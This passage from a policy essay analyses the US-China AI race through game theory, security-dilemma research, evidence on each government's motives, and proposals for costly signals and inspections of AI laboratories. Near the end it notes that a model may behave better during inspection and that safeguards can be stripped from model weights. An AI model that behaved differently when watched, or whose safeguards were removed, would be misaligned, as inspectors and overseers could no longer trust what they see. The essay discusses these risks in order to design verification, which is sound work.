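Officials could accept such a risk without believing the slogan, and frightened officials would accept more risk if they underrated the rival's caution. Suppose a government values victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 0.7, so it would much rather lose than see a disaster. If racing guaranteed victory and holding back guaranteed defeat, it should accept up to a 30 percent risk of losing control. If it thought its rival's program had a 25 percent chance of escaping control, defeat would be worth only 0.525, and it should accept a risk of up to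 47.5 percent.

Whether states race also depends on how bad officials think a disaster would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. By their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race will race if they think a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Above that level, both can hold back if they trust each other, as in the stag hunt. Above about 8.9 times, a state should hold back whatever its rival does. These thresholds depend on the model's other settings, but they show that a government can believe in the danger and still race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared dangers to a race model could make cooperation possible.

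Fear of the rival can also crowd out fear of AI, so that officials never estimate the danger from AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes domination by an opponent as an immediate risk and misalignment as a prospective one. In its model of an arms race, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That formula has no term for a disaster, so slowing down to improve safety while the rival continues always counts as a loss. An official who thinks this way has no estimate of the risk to revise, unlike one who has weighed a 15 percent risk, accepted it, and might reconsider if the estimate rose to 40 percent.

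### Do governments reason this way?

Good evidence suggests that some American officials see AI as a race they must win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended racing to AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Neither the slogan nor the recommendation sets a limit on acceptable risk, so both fit crowding out better than a deliberate gamble. But they are poor guides to what officials weigh in private. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so there is even less evidence of how Chinese leaders would weigh the two dangers.

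Governments have knowingly accepted some danger to gain an advantage over a rival. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war by accident. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, scientists in both the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons program said they had favoured performance over safety because they feared a rival would catch up. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act on the possibility of a bomb, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

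The Manhattan Project also provides evidence to the contrary. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. When Robert Oppenheimer asked what risk of this would be acceptable, Arthur Compton, another senior physicist, answered three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues place the exchange after Germany's defeat, when the pressure of the race had eased. But Stafford and colleagues trace Teller's worry to meetings in the summer of 1942, when a German bomb still seemed possible. If Compton set his limit then, he insisted on a very small risk even while fearing a terrible enemy. However, nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced AI as confidently as the physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn.

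Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have started to take that danger more seriously. In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government. The next month, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes. These steps are evidence against complete crowding out, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and none of the measures required a country to give up much of its position in the race. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some time when they paused work in 2026, but these were company decisions, so they are weak evidence of what either government would sacrifice while it believed that a careless rival was close behind.

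## When distrust of a rival is justified

A government that distrusts its rival may be right. Jervis accepted that distrust of Germany was justified in the 1930s, and in 2001 he argued that even the Cold War was not mainly a security dilemma. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls that this argument surprised him so much that he asked Jervis, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" Jervis thought that fear and weapons made the conflict worse, but that it came from a clash of social systems with incompatible ideas of how to order the world. On this view, neither side could feel safe until Soviet foreign policy changed. The United States and China may have the same kind of conflict.

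### States that want more than safety

In 1996 the political scientist Randall Schweller disputed the idea that the security dilemma can explain conflict without an aggressor. That explanation requires all states to be content with what they have, and he pointed out that many are not. The usual reply is that even a content state can't be sure the others are content too. But that doubt is reasonable only because aggressors exist, just as people lock their doors because there are some burglars, even if most of their neighbours are honest.

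In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) makes a related criticism of realism, the school that explains world politics by power and anarchy. Both of its main versions assume that states pursue security, so neither fully accounts for gambles such as Russia's war on Ukraine. Rendall argues that a state can survive while following many different policies, so competition does not reliably eliminate reckless states.

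Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, asks whether a rival is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety, and whether it is insecure. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, while the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. Glaser's main criticism is that both models leave out the state that is greedy and insecure, which threats frighten and concessions may encourage.

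Greed and fear can also reinforce each other. Leaders may justify expansion as self-defence until they believe it themselves, or provoke other countries into an alliance and then feel surrounded. Sincere fear in Beijing or Washington therefore does not prove that a government's aims are modest. A state that wants only security can also be dangerous, because it may start a war to get it.

The right policy depends on whether a rival is greedy, insecure or both. According to Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, which for the United States would mean strengthening its military advantages and weakening the rival's economy. If China is insecure, those steps could add to the danger. If China is both greedy and insecure, the United States would need defences that frighten it as little as possible. For AI, that might mean protecting American networks and model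 weights while leaving Chinese civilian industry alone, though the history of chip controls shows how hard it is to keep security measures from affecting civilian industry.

Glaser adds that a rival's response may depend on who gains power in that country. An American threat could strengthen Chinese hawks even if no Chinese official changed their mind about the United States, and a concession could strengthen officials who had argued for restraint.

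In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson, who worked in the Pentagon under President Obama, doubts that either China or the United States has purely defensive intentions. Jackson cites Xi Jinping's priority of having the army ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and also sees good reason to think that the United States wants to change the existing order in its own favour. Jackson finds it easier to identify aggressive and defensive individuals than to label a whole state. But nearly everyone who shapes opinion in both capitals is a hawk, and officials who want only security are under pressure not to look weak.

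### Distrust without bias

Two states that want only security can also come to distrust each other without reasoning badly. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, used a mathematical model of an arms race to show that a build-up should make an unbiased observer more afraid. Frightened states build weapons, but aggressive states do so more often, so a build-up is some evidence of aggression.

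Suppose a government thinks that 75 out of 100 possible rivals want only security and 25 are greedy. All the greedy ones would expand their AI programs, and so would 45 of the other 75, out of fear. If the rival expands, the chance that it wants only security drops from 75 percent to 64 percent (45 of 70). In the earlier example, a government needed to be two-thirds confident of its rival's restraint before holding back. If only security-seeking rivals would return its restraint, seeing the rival expand is enough to make the government race.

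The government has used its evidence correctly, yet in 45 of the 70 cases it will be racing against a rival that was only afraid. The rival will see it racing and can reason in the same way. A historian who later finds in the archives that both governments were frightened may rightly conclude that they misjudged each other, but the figures show that bias need not have been the cause. Better evidence would help these governments more than a warning about bias.

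*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three gaps in information that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or is able to do. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the rival has done, and in their usage it does not imply bias. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival believes about one's own side. Their 2025 chapter illustrates misunderstanding with ancient Greece, where Athens might have built ships to affirm the existing order and assumed that Sparta understood this, while Sparta took them as an aggressive move.

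All three could arise over AI. American officials don't know whether Beijing wants safety or dominance. They also can't see whether a Chinese laboratory really stopped a dangerous experiment, and they may wrongly assume that Beijing has recognised an American pause in training as caution. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that states that deal with each other repeatedly may learn about each other gradually, but they can also fall into spirals, get trapped in conflict or go through cycles of it.

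### The American case for alarm

*Red Lines*, Daniel Remler's June 2026 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), bases its alarm mainly on China's political system. A 2017 law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts." Remler accepts that practical difficulties slow the army's use of civilian technology, but argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse the Communist Party. Under a 2021 rule, anyone in China who finds a security flaw in a network product must tell the government before telling the public, which gives Chinese intelligence early knowledge of it.

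Some of the evidence concerns conduct. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, described a DeepSeek-powered system that built psychological profiles and created false identities for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company's clients included the Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan.

Other evidence suggests that some Chinese models have poor safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. On a test of harmful questions about biology, the refusal rate of Tencent's models fell from 98 to 6 percent when the company released newer versions, and ByteDance's fell from 96 to 7 percent. The rates recovered after public tests exposed the problem. Remler infers that Chinese developers add safeguards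 to match published scores. A developer that cared about safety would also fix a fault once someone found it, but a careful one would probably have tested for it before release.

Remler acknowledges that outsiders can't fully assess the army's use of AI from public sources, and that current models are still unreliable on a battlefield. Western researchers also run many of their most rigorous tests only on American models, so they know less about how Chinese models would perform.

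The argument is weakest on whether China takes misaligned AI seriously. *Red Lines* mostly leaves uncontrolled behaviour to other research, because the risk is not specifically Chinese, and calls China's rules for AI "an instrument of political control". The rules are partly that, but a party that tolerates no independent centre of power should also want to prevent an AI system from becoming one. The rules also require developers to document public AI products and pass a security assessment before release, which might help the state notice a model that its makers can't control. So even if China is hostile, that is not much evidence that it is careless about losing control of AI.

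In July 2026 Reuters reported further evidence from Chinese military research. Its review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in The Citizen as *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, found researchers using the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems. In this technique, called distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's answers and can then run cheaply on local equipment.

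One army unit could not put classified material into a commercial American model, so its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close ties to the weapons industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic warned that a distilled model, one trained on another model's output, may lose the original's safeguards.

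This is good evidence that Chinese military researchers learn from American AI when they can, but weaker evidence of their motives. An army would want the best models available whether it was frightened or ambitious. The two American models were also old or small by 2026. The review describes a drone system and a target-recognition system made with distillation, but it does not report that either learned from an American model. In its earlier work on Chinese military purchasing, Reuters could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

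China rejected the American complaints about distillation, accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies had benefited from similar practices. The Chinese developer Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model this way.

### The Chinese case for alarm

A Chinese analyst could write a similar report about the United States from American documents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, opens by stating that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". American think tanks are just as direct. CNAS (2025) argues that American leadership in computing power can "crowd out China's expanding sphere of technology influence", and *Red Lines* says the most effective policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI".

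Some proposals threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule, and Chinese leaders can see that danger without any attribution bias. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then have to become liberal democracies to share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI.

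The chip controls also hurt Chinese companies, as both American supporters and Chinese critics of the controls agree. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, the technology analyst Lindsay Gorman defended the controls by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, who complained that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A founder of Zhipu admitted in early 2026 that the gap with American models might be widening.

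China can point to military use too. *Red Lines* reports that Anthropic's Claude models assisted with targeting in Iran in 2026, which helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A Chinese official might conclude that any leading American lab will serve the military in a war. But Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* mentions reported tensions between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of its models, and the official should also consider that an American company can at least argue with its government in public.

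The case has other weaknesses. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology, a commercial aim more than a military one. Washington has also repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

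American concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to slowing China in particular, according to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that tougher American measures will lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. American talk of dominance also weakens Chinese supporters of caution. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said the opening line of the Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

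### People who gain from a race

Talk of a race can also spread because it is useful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the AI race, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Rendall and colleagues quote this with approval. They think that some of these people believe the story and that others may be inflating the threat, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. (Whether China is in fact racing to AGI is a separate question, on which the public evidence is mixed.)

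The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces the story back to 2017. That year China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook had been courting the Chinese government in 2016, warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

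The military suppliers Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." Opponents of domestic safety measures thus used the race as an argument, regardless of what China was doing.

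Companies have drawn opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Phenomenal World (2025) links the shift from controls to exports with American technology companies that had earned about as much as they could under the controls. The companies' recommendations match their business interests more closely than we would expect if everyone were responding only to evidence about China.

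Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats, citing Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991). Snyder argued that a small group may gain a lot from an aggressive policy while the rest of the country shares the burden. Such groups often know more than the public about the threat, which makes their claims hard to check. The groups also support each other's demands. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy wanted a fleet, and landowners wanted tariffs on grain. The combined policy antagonised Britain and Russia.

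Glaser gives an example from the Cold War, when American supporters of missiles with several warheads exaggerated Soviet progress towards the same weapon. When the United States built these missiles, the Soviets saw them as an increased threat. A self-interested exaggeration can therefore frighten a rival and start a real spiral.

Some of the evidence about China now comes from AI companies. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had stolen its intellectual property through distillation, and Anthropic made similar accusations against Chinese laboratories. Both companies would benefit from restrictions on those competitors, but Just Security reports that Google had documented similar attempts to copy its models and that Microsoft's researchers had noticed suspicious activity as early as 2024. A company has a right to complain about a real theft even if the complaint also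 helps its business.

Defenders of the race idea can make the same reply more generally. China's 2017 plan was real, and so are its army's contracts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which has no AI products to sell, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. Gorman and the former congressman Will Hurd argue that chip controls give the United States a real advantage in it, and their argument can be sound whether or not anyone profits from that advantage. *Red Lines* makes a different defence. It calls the race a poor framework because what matters is what Chinese systems can do, not how far behind they are. On that view, a Chinese cyberattack would be just as dangerous even if companies had oversold the race.

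Sincere belief is also hard to distinguish from financial interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world had to stay ahead of China, partly so that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety. Shortly afterwards he started an investment fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Since the essay came first, he may have been investing in what he already believed. Rendall and colleagues respond to the argument itself by pointing out that the Trump administration wants AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be aligned.

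Funding is an equally poor guide to who is right. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supported *Red Lines* and is the main funder of Transformer, though the two reach nearly opposite conclusions about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors looked mainly at American actors, but interest may have shaped China's view of the rivalry too. Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Washington bans sales of American chips to China, and Chinese officers can cite American AI when they ask for larger budgets.

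### What each explanation predicts

Misperception, hostility and interest can all contribute to the same policy, but they lead us to expect different things.

| | Misperception | Real hostility | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After a concession** | A frightened rival relaxes, though the other side may see this as weakness | The rival accepts the concession and demands more | Groups that gain from rivalry call the concession a mistake, whatever the rival does |
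| **After private access to good evidence** | The rival's plans prove more defensive than expected, and alarm falls, perhaps slowly | The rival's plans confirm the alarm | Insiders are calmer in private than in public |
| **Who is most alarmed** | People with a hostile picture of the rival, whether or not they gain from it | People who know most about the rival's conduct | People whose sales, budgets or careers depend on the threat |
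| **When a company's business changes** | Its view of the rival stays the same | Its view of the rival stays the same | Its view of the rival, or of the right policy, changes too |

Unbiased distrust of a rival that wants only security would look much like misperception at first. It should fade faster once good evidence arrives.

Researchers have tested the first prediction only in part. In experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, some Chinese respondents saw an American step to calm a crisis as a sign of weakness. These respondents were members of the public, so their answers don't show how an aggressive or a frightened government acts after receiving a concession. The relaxed controls on the H200 chip might test the prediction for AI, but Washington also had commercial reasons for relaxing them, so Beijing would have had reason not to see the change as a concession.

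The missile gap is the nearest thing to a test of private access. The United States kept building missiles after it discovered that the Soviet lead did not exist. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a fixed enemy image or an accurate belief that the Soviets would build more later. For AI, historians would have to compare what officials and executives said in private with what they told the public, and most of those records are still closed.

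In the survey experiments of 2016, before the idea of an AI race took hold, ordinary Chinese and Americans already judged the other country's motives more harshly than their own country's. They had little to gain personally, so self-interest can't fully explain the distrust between the two countries, although it may explain why so much of that distrust became attached to AI.

Only anecdotes support the last prediction, and the one about Zuckerberg is ambiguous because China published its AI plan between his jog in Beijing and his testimony in Washington. A better test would follow many companies over time and check whether their warnings about China changed when they lost access to the Chinese market, won a military contract or faced a new safety law. Lobbying records and public statements are dated, so researchers could run this test without secret evidence.

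## Signals and verification that can change a rival's judgment

Governments rarely let a rival see their plans, so theories of reassurance focus on visible actions that a peaceful state would take and a hostile one would not. With AI, a government has to show both that it does not mean to use its systems to dominate the rival and that it keeps those systems under control, and good evidence for one may not support the other.

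### Small concessions and costly signals

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse the arms race without waiting for a treaty. One side would announce a series of small concessions and carry them out on schedule, even if the rival did nothing at first. It would invite the rival to respond in kind, and make larger concessions if the rival did. Each concession had to be easy for the rival to check, and none could leave the side making it unable to retaliate.

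President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both superpowers, so the announcement may not have been the main reason for the treaty.

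A small concession carries little risk for the state that makes it, but a hostile government can also make one to get its rival to relax. Andrew Kydd, whose model of justified distrust appeared earlier, worked out how large a concession must be to avoid this problem. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the theory and test it in a laboratory.

Kydd's model has two rounds and two kinds of state. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, as in the stag hunt, while a hostile state would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Both lose equally if the other side betrays them, but only the hostile state gives up a gain when it cooperates. So there should always be a level of first-round risk that a benign state will accept and a hostile one will not. If the two sides start with less trust, the first round must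 have lower stakes.

The payoffs in Yoder and Haynes's experiment show how this works. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both players cooperate, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defect, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. A hostile player earns 67 cents if both cooperate and $1 for defecting against a cooperator, and the other two payoffs are the same. The first round uses the same payoffs multiplied by a number that sets its stakes.

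Suppose a third of the players are benign, and everyone takes cooperation in the first round as proof of good intentions. If the first round's stakes are a fifth of the second's, a hostile player earns 60 cents on average by cooperating first and then defecting, compared with 44 cents by defecting from the start. Hostile players therefore have reason to cooperate at first, so cooperation is weak evidence of good intentions. If the two rounds have equal stakes, a hostile player earns 78 cents by pretending and 89 cents by defecting immediately, while a benign player earns 89 cents by cooperating first and 78 cents by defecting. First-round behavior then distinguishes the two kinds of player. But if the first round is worth more than twice the second, even a benign player does better by defecting.

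### The end of the Cold War

Kydd tested the theory on the end of the Cold War. In August 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The US government declined and treated the offer largely as propaganda. A state planning aggression could also have stopped testing for a few months without losing much.

Gorbachev gave up more in his later concessions. Under the missile treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors onto its bases. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

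The Soviet troop cut of 1956, which Dulles dismissed, was more than twice as large as the 1988 cut, but it left the Soviet army able to crush the Hungarian uprising. The 1988 cut removed tanks that the Soviet Union would have needed to invade Western Europe. A concession that gives up something a hostile state would need is more convincing than a larger one that does not.

The case fits Kydd's theory but does not prove it. Reagan told reporters that "evil empire" belonged to another era months before Gorbachev announced the troop cut, so he did not wait for the signals a hostile state would be least willing to send. His successor, George H. W. Bush, had seen more of those signals but still began 1989 with a long review of policy towards Moscow. The Soviet economy was also in serious trouble, so an observer who reasoned as Dulles did could have attributed every concession to weakness and been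 partly right.

### The reassurance game

Researchers can vary the level of trust in a laboratory, which they cannot do with a historical case such as the 1980s. Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's game at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. In each of 18 sessions, participants played between 24 and 43 games with randomly chosen partners, which produced 8,046 observations. A computer assigned each player a benign or hostile type. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They also knew the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

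The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice those stakes. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right. They also said how confident they were in the guess.

Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. As the first-round stakes rose, hostile players stopped cooperating sooner than benign ones. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperation had been riskier. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

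However, they cooperated far less often than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, every benign pair should have cooperated in the second round. When Yoder and Haynes combined the three levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate at any level of stakes was just over 40 percent. Even when players knew that two-thirds of the others were benign, the highest rate was 54 percent.

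Prior trust mattered more than Kydd expected when he wrote that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". When only a third of the players were benign, 60 to 80 percent of pairs of benign players failed to cooperate, even with moderate stakes.

Part of the reason was excessive suspicion. Benign players defected in the first round 43 percent of the time when cooperating would have earned them more. In one of these situations, cooperating was worth 91 cents on average and defecting 65 cents. The players who defected also judged their partners less accurately. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their trust by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 points among players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Practice did not help, since players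 behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the beginning.

Offensive realists argue that states must always assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes reject this as a rule for rational states but think some people do behave this way. If so, whether reassurance works depends partly on who holds office in the rival state.

Experienced officials may reason better than students playing for small sums, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. But the students knew the exact chance that a partner was benign, and they saw every move clearly. A Chinese official does not know that chance for the United States, and often cannot see whether an American laboratory has made a cooperative move.

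Real signals also persuade some people more than others. Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun studied how Americans reacted to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and found that those who least needed reassurance changed their minds the most. Kertzer and other co-authors have found that groups change their views less than individuals do after a signal. A concession that convinces one member of a cabinet or Party committee may therefore not persuade the whole body, and members who see any conciliatory step as weakness may argue for more pressure.

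### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this research to AI. It sorts costly signals by when the sender bears the costs and whether those costs depend on what the sender does later.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
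| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | Building facilities for testing AI |
| **Installment cost** | Later, whatever it does | Keeping account of how data centres use their AI chips |
| **Reducible cost** | Now, but it may recover some of the price | Investing in models whose reasoning people can interpret |

A careless government might also pay for test facilities and interpretable models, because they help developers sell better products. A measure is a good signal only if it burdens a careless government more than a careful one.

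A pause in training could serve as this kind of signal. A government that expects the first superintelligence to dominate the world would give up a great deal by stopping for six months, while one that mainly fears losing control would give up less because it wanted time for safety work anyway. By Kydd's logic, a pause of a few days would sacrifice too little to prove anything, and an open-ended pause while the rival continued would be too dangerous even for a careful government. A pause of several months might be credible if the rival could check it.

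Private companies complicate signaling because they develop most advanced AI and may weigh potential losses differently from their government. CSET notes that public and private leaders are more credible when their messages agree, but in the United States those messages have often differed. Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down while the official AI Action Plan still referred to global dominance. A Chinese official could therefore believe the company and still expect Washington to race.

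### When a lead changes the sender

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear an American lead in AI. They worry that a nuclear-armed state might attack first if it expected the United States to use powerful AI to destroy its independence. They want the United States to show that it would not do this even if it could, and they identify two obstacles.

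They call one of these the power shift problem. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a state could gain from overwhelming power. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals with AI, and a restrained government would gain 20 from using the same AI peacefully. Either loses everything if a rival attacks before the AI is ready. Both would give up 10 for a display of restraint that prevented the attack. If the display required giving up 50, only the aggressive government would make it, so the larger sacrifice would be worse evidence of restraint.

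Patell and Guest expect little from sunk costs and installment costs, because the sender incurs them whatever it does later, so they do not make aggression less attractive. Tying hands does change the later choice, but the usual penalty for breaking the commitment is a loss of reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world would have less to fear from foreign disapproval.

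Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, and suggest that the United States could place valuable assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its promise. In the example above, an aggressive government would prefer to keep its word only if the deposit were worth more than 80. No government has made a deposit close to that size, and it is unclear who could keep it safe from such a powerful state.

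The other obstacle is that intentions change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who stay in office may want more once they can get it. Even an honest signal in 2026 shows only what the current government intends. Safety policy can change just as easily, as Chinese officials could see when President Trump revoked Biden's order on sharing safety test results.

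The problem is hardest if the rival is certain that the United States will acquire such power and wants to abuse it. A real rival will probably be unsure of both, and may expect to catch up later. Restraint then only has to reassure the rival enough, and for long enough, that an attack does not seem worthwhile. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weak measures. They count diplomacy among these because regular meetings provide fresh evidence about whether intentions have changed, even though private assurances are easy to give insincerely.

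A more ambitious idea is to make aggression impossible by building AI systems that would refuse to help with it. Developers already write documents that describe how a model should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to these. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Even a system limited to scientific research might help invent a weapon or build a successor without the same limits.

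Such a guarantee could also make misaligned AI more dangerous. To be permanent, it would have to stop the owner from changing the system's goals, and many researchers think people must be able to change those goals to correct a system that goes wrong. A measure that reassured Beijing about American intentions might leave both countries less able to stop an accident.

### Showing that AI is benign

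In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 American election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage calls an AI developer benign if it poses no significant danger to outsiders. Outsiders should have good reason to believe that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let its technology be stolen. Its statements about risks, precautions and uses should be complete and accurate. It should not be planning deliberate harm, and outsiders should get enough warning to act if that changed.

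This test is much broader than Patell and Guest's. A government could convince its rival that it did not want to dominate anyone and still fail this test because its laboratories were careless. Brundage considers the work urgent because good evidence of a competitor's caution would let developers be more careful themselves.

Brundage thinks the problem may be solvable. Rival states have inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites, and international inspectors visit chemical factories without taking their trade secrets. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their methods worked. Brundage would like a similar trial for AI, beginning with commercial systems. Armed forces might eventually test some of each other's systems, but only after much more preparation.

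The proposal also includes rewards for whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. An employee might know that a laboratory had shown inspectors a safer model than the one it used, a deception no satellite could reveal. The reward would have to be large, since an engineer who reported a secret military project could face prison or worse in either country. Brundage recognises that the reward might also attract false reports.

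### Checking precautions as well as chips

Chips are a natural place to begin verification because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Inspectors could count them, and records from data centres might show whether a company had used enough computing power to train a large new model. That would help to verify a pause, but it would not show whether engineers had contained their existing model or tested it for deception.

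Some precautions would be fairly easy to check if a laboratory let inspectors in. Inspectors could watch staff stop a training job, try to reach the internet from inside an isolated network, or choose a sample of alarms and ask how staff had responded. They could also test a model themselves, record a digital fingerprint of its weights, and check later that the laboratory was still using the same version. The later check matters because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

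Inspectors would find it harder to show that these precautions were enough. A model may behave better during an inspection, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that even experts with good access may miss a serious problem. An inspection could reasonably change a rival's opinion of how much effort a laboratory puts into safety, but it could do less to settle whether the laboratory's AI is safe.

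Claims that something does not exist are even harder to verify. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to know about the systems it has examined and believe that no powerful systems remain hidden. To rule out a secret data centre, inspectors might have to track most of a country's computing power. Counting chips therefore still helps in judging precautions, because a government that shows off one careful laboratory may be hiding another.

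Openness can expose secrets, since records of how a laboratory tests a model also contain clues to how the model was built. But Brundage cites Volkswagen's false emissions results as a reminder that a company's own word is not enough, even for something as simple as a car. A neutral auditor could examine the records and report only whether the laboratory had met an agreed standard, though it would be difficult to find one that both Washington and Beijing trusted. Governments could also require every company to disclose the same information, so that being open put no company at a disadvantage.

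Brundage also suggests that the two sides could share information step by step as trust grows, much as in Osgood's plan. The laboratory game suggests how to choose the steps. A brochure about safety policy would persuade no one, because a careless laboratory could easily publish one too, and full access to the newest model would be too risky to offer. An American laboratory might instead open the complete safety records of a model it had already retired, and a Chinese one could do the same. The records would reveal few current secrets, but a careless laboratory would have reason to fear opening them.

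If American researchers share a test that catches models deceiving their users, Chinese researchers can run it on Chinese models and believe the result without trusting American motives. The test can show Beijing that the danger is not confined to American systems, although it cannot show that an American laboratory is careful. American researchers can likewise run Chinese tests on American models. Governments might accept this exchange more readily than inspections because neither has to open a laboratory to the other.

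### The agreements of September 2026

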